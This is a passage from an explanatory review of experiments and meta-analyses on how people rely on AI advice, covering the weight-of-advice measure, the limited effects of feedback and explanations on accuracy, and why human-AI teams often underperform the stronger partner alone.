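To measure reliance, the researchers calculated how far people moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

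Someone who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 80% and settles on 60% has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. Ahn and colleagues call this measure "behavioral trust".

Feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. It improved accuracy much less, by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.05 in the second, where the change was not significant. Explanations had no reliable effect on reliance and no significant effect on accuracy. They also worked no better with feedback than without it, which counts against Berger and colleagues' suggestion.

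Exploratory analyses suggest why accuracy rose so little. With feedback, people more often went past the AI's estimate, for example by moving from 40% to 90% when the AI's estimate was 70%. This happened in 21% of cases with feedback and 8% without. They also moved away from the AI's estimate more often (7% compared with 3%). People tended to follow the AI less after following it had made their estimate for the previous couple worse, even though one bad estimate is weak evidence about the next couple.

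This reaction resembles the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found, but here feedback increased reliance overall. Participants' first estimates were less accurate than the AI's on average, so feedback usually showed them that following the AI's advice would have helped.

The experiment is strong evidence that a little feedback does not make explanations useful, but it is a poor test of learning over a longer period. The AI was right about 79% of the time on ordinary test data, so a participant might have seen only two or three clear mistakes. Whether two people want to meet again also depends on many things that no explanation could include. A better test would use hundreds of cases, on a task where some kinds of explanation are associated with AI errors.

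### What the averages leave out

These reviews pooled scores such as accuracy, which can stay the same even when reliance changes a lot. Suppose an explanation makes people accept right advice 80% of the time instead of 70%, and wrong advice 70% of the time instead of 60%. The table shows the results for 100 yes-or-no cases in which a person initially disagrees with the AI.

| Cases where the AI is right | Extra right answers accepted | Extra wrong answers accepted | Change in correct answers |
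|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 7 | 3 | +4 |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 30 | 3 | 7 | −4 |

The explanation has the same effect on people in every row, but a meta-analysis of the three results would give an average of zero. Explanations can therefore change people's behaviour even when the average is close to zero, as Haag's is. Haag also points out that accuracy does not measure trust calibration, decision time or long-term learning.

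The results also vary widely. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation between effect sizes in their main comparison reflects something other than sampling error, so the average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular system. About nine in ten of the effect sizes came from tasks where people chose between options or gave a number. All of them came from laboratory or online experiments, so we can't learn from them how a radiologist treats an AI after a year of daily use.

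The AI systems were also far weaker than those of 2026. Vaccaro's search ended in June 2023. More than a quarter of the effect sizes came from studies of simple statistical models, and others came from studies that simulated the AI.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later meta-analysis by the same researchers, pools studies of generative AI. AI agents find the papers, extract the numbers and update the results. By October 2026 it included 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers had not tested the AI alone.

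In this newer set, teams gained more over people alone when the AI gave an explanation. This may mean that explanations from language models are more useful, but the comparison is again between different experiments. It also can't show whether people used the explanations to catch errors or merely followed a better AI more often. Humans checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

Conversation may matter more than explanation. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed answers from 667 people to questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. People working alone were right 55.5% of the time. Working with a language model raised their accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points for GPT-4o and 16 for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that was right only 39% of the time alone. People improved even on questions that the model could not solve by itself.

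The researchers then applied the same method to Bansal and colleagues' data, in which people received an answer but couldn't discuss it. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. Those with advice could only accept or reject the answer, whereas people in a conversation can ask about a doubtful step or rephrase the question. The two datasets also differed in their tasks and participants, so conversation may not explain the whole difference in results. The newer meta-analysis covers generative AI and still finds that people working with AI do worse than the better of the two alone, so being able to talk to the AI evidently doesn't prevent these losses in general.

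### When the AI is the stronger partner

The AI already outperformed the person in two thirds of the effect sizes that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024. As AI improves, it will outperform people on more tasks. If the pattern holds, people will still do better with AI than without it, but human-AI teams will more often do worse than the AI alone.

Overruling an AI correctly gets harder as the AI becomes more accurate. On yes-or-no questions, a person must be right at least half the times she overrules the AI to match its accuracy. Suppose she overrules it in 10 of 100 cases. If the AI is right 73% of the time, she matches it by catching 5 of its 27 errors. If it is right 95% of the time, she has to catch all 5 of its errors.

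The pattern has exceptions, however. In Riedl and Weidmann's data, GPT-4o was right 71% of the time, well above people alone, but people working with it did better than either did alone. A person who is less accurate than the AI can also help if she gets the cases that suit her, as in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking task. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which an AI estimated whether it or a person was more likely to classify each image correctly, and passed on the images that suited the person. People alone were right 67% of the time, the AI alone 75% and the combination 84%.

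Only four of the 370 effect sizes in the 2024 review came from experiments that divided the work between people and AI in advance, and in one of those experiments the human-AI team did not outperform people alone. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better team results in comparisons with both people alone and whichever of the person or the AI performed better alone, though the researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test.

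Keeping a person involved can also be justified when it lowers average accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues note that in radiology or bail decisions, a few errors may be so harmful that preventing them is worth some extra minor ones. Judging that trade-off requires measuring the total harm from errors, which few experiments report. Where a person has to make the decision anyway, the pooled results favour giving them AI support.

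Better AI also makes feedback less informative. Someone who checks 30 answers from an AI that is right 95% of the time will see one or two mistakes, too few to learn what they have in common. Designers could let people practise on a set with many more errors, or warn them about known weak spots, as Cabrera and colleagues did with the woodpeckers. Both methods require designers to know where the AI fails, and they often don't because of capability uncertainty.
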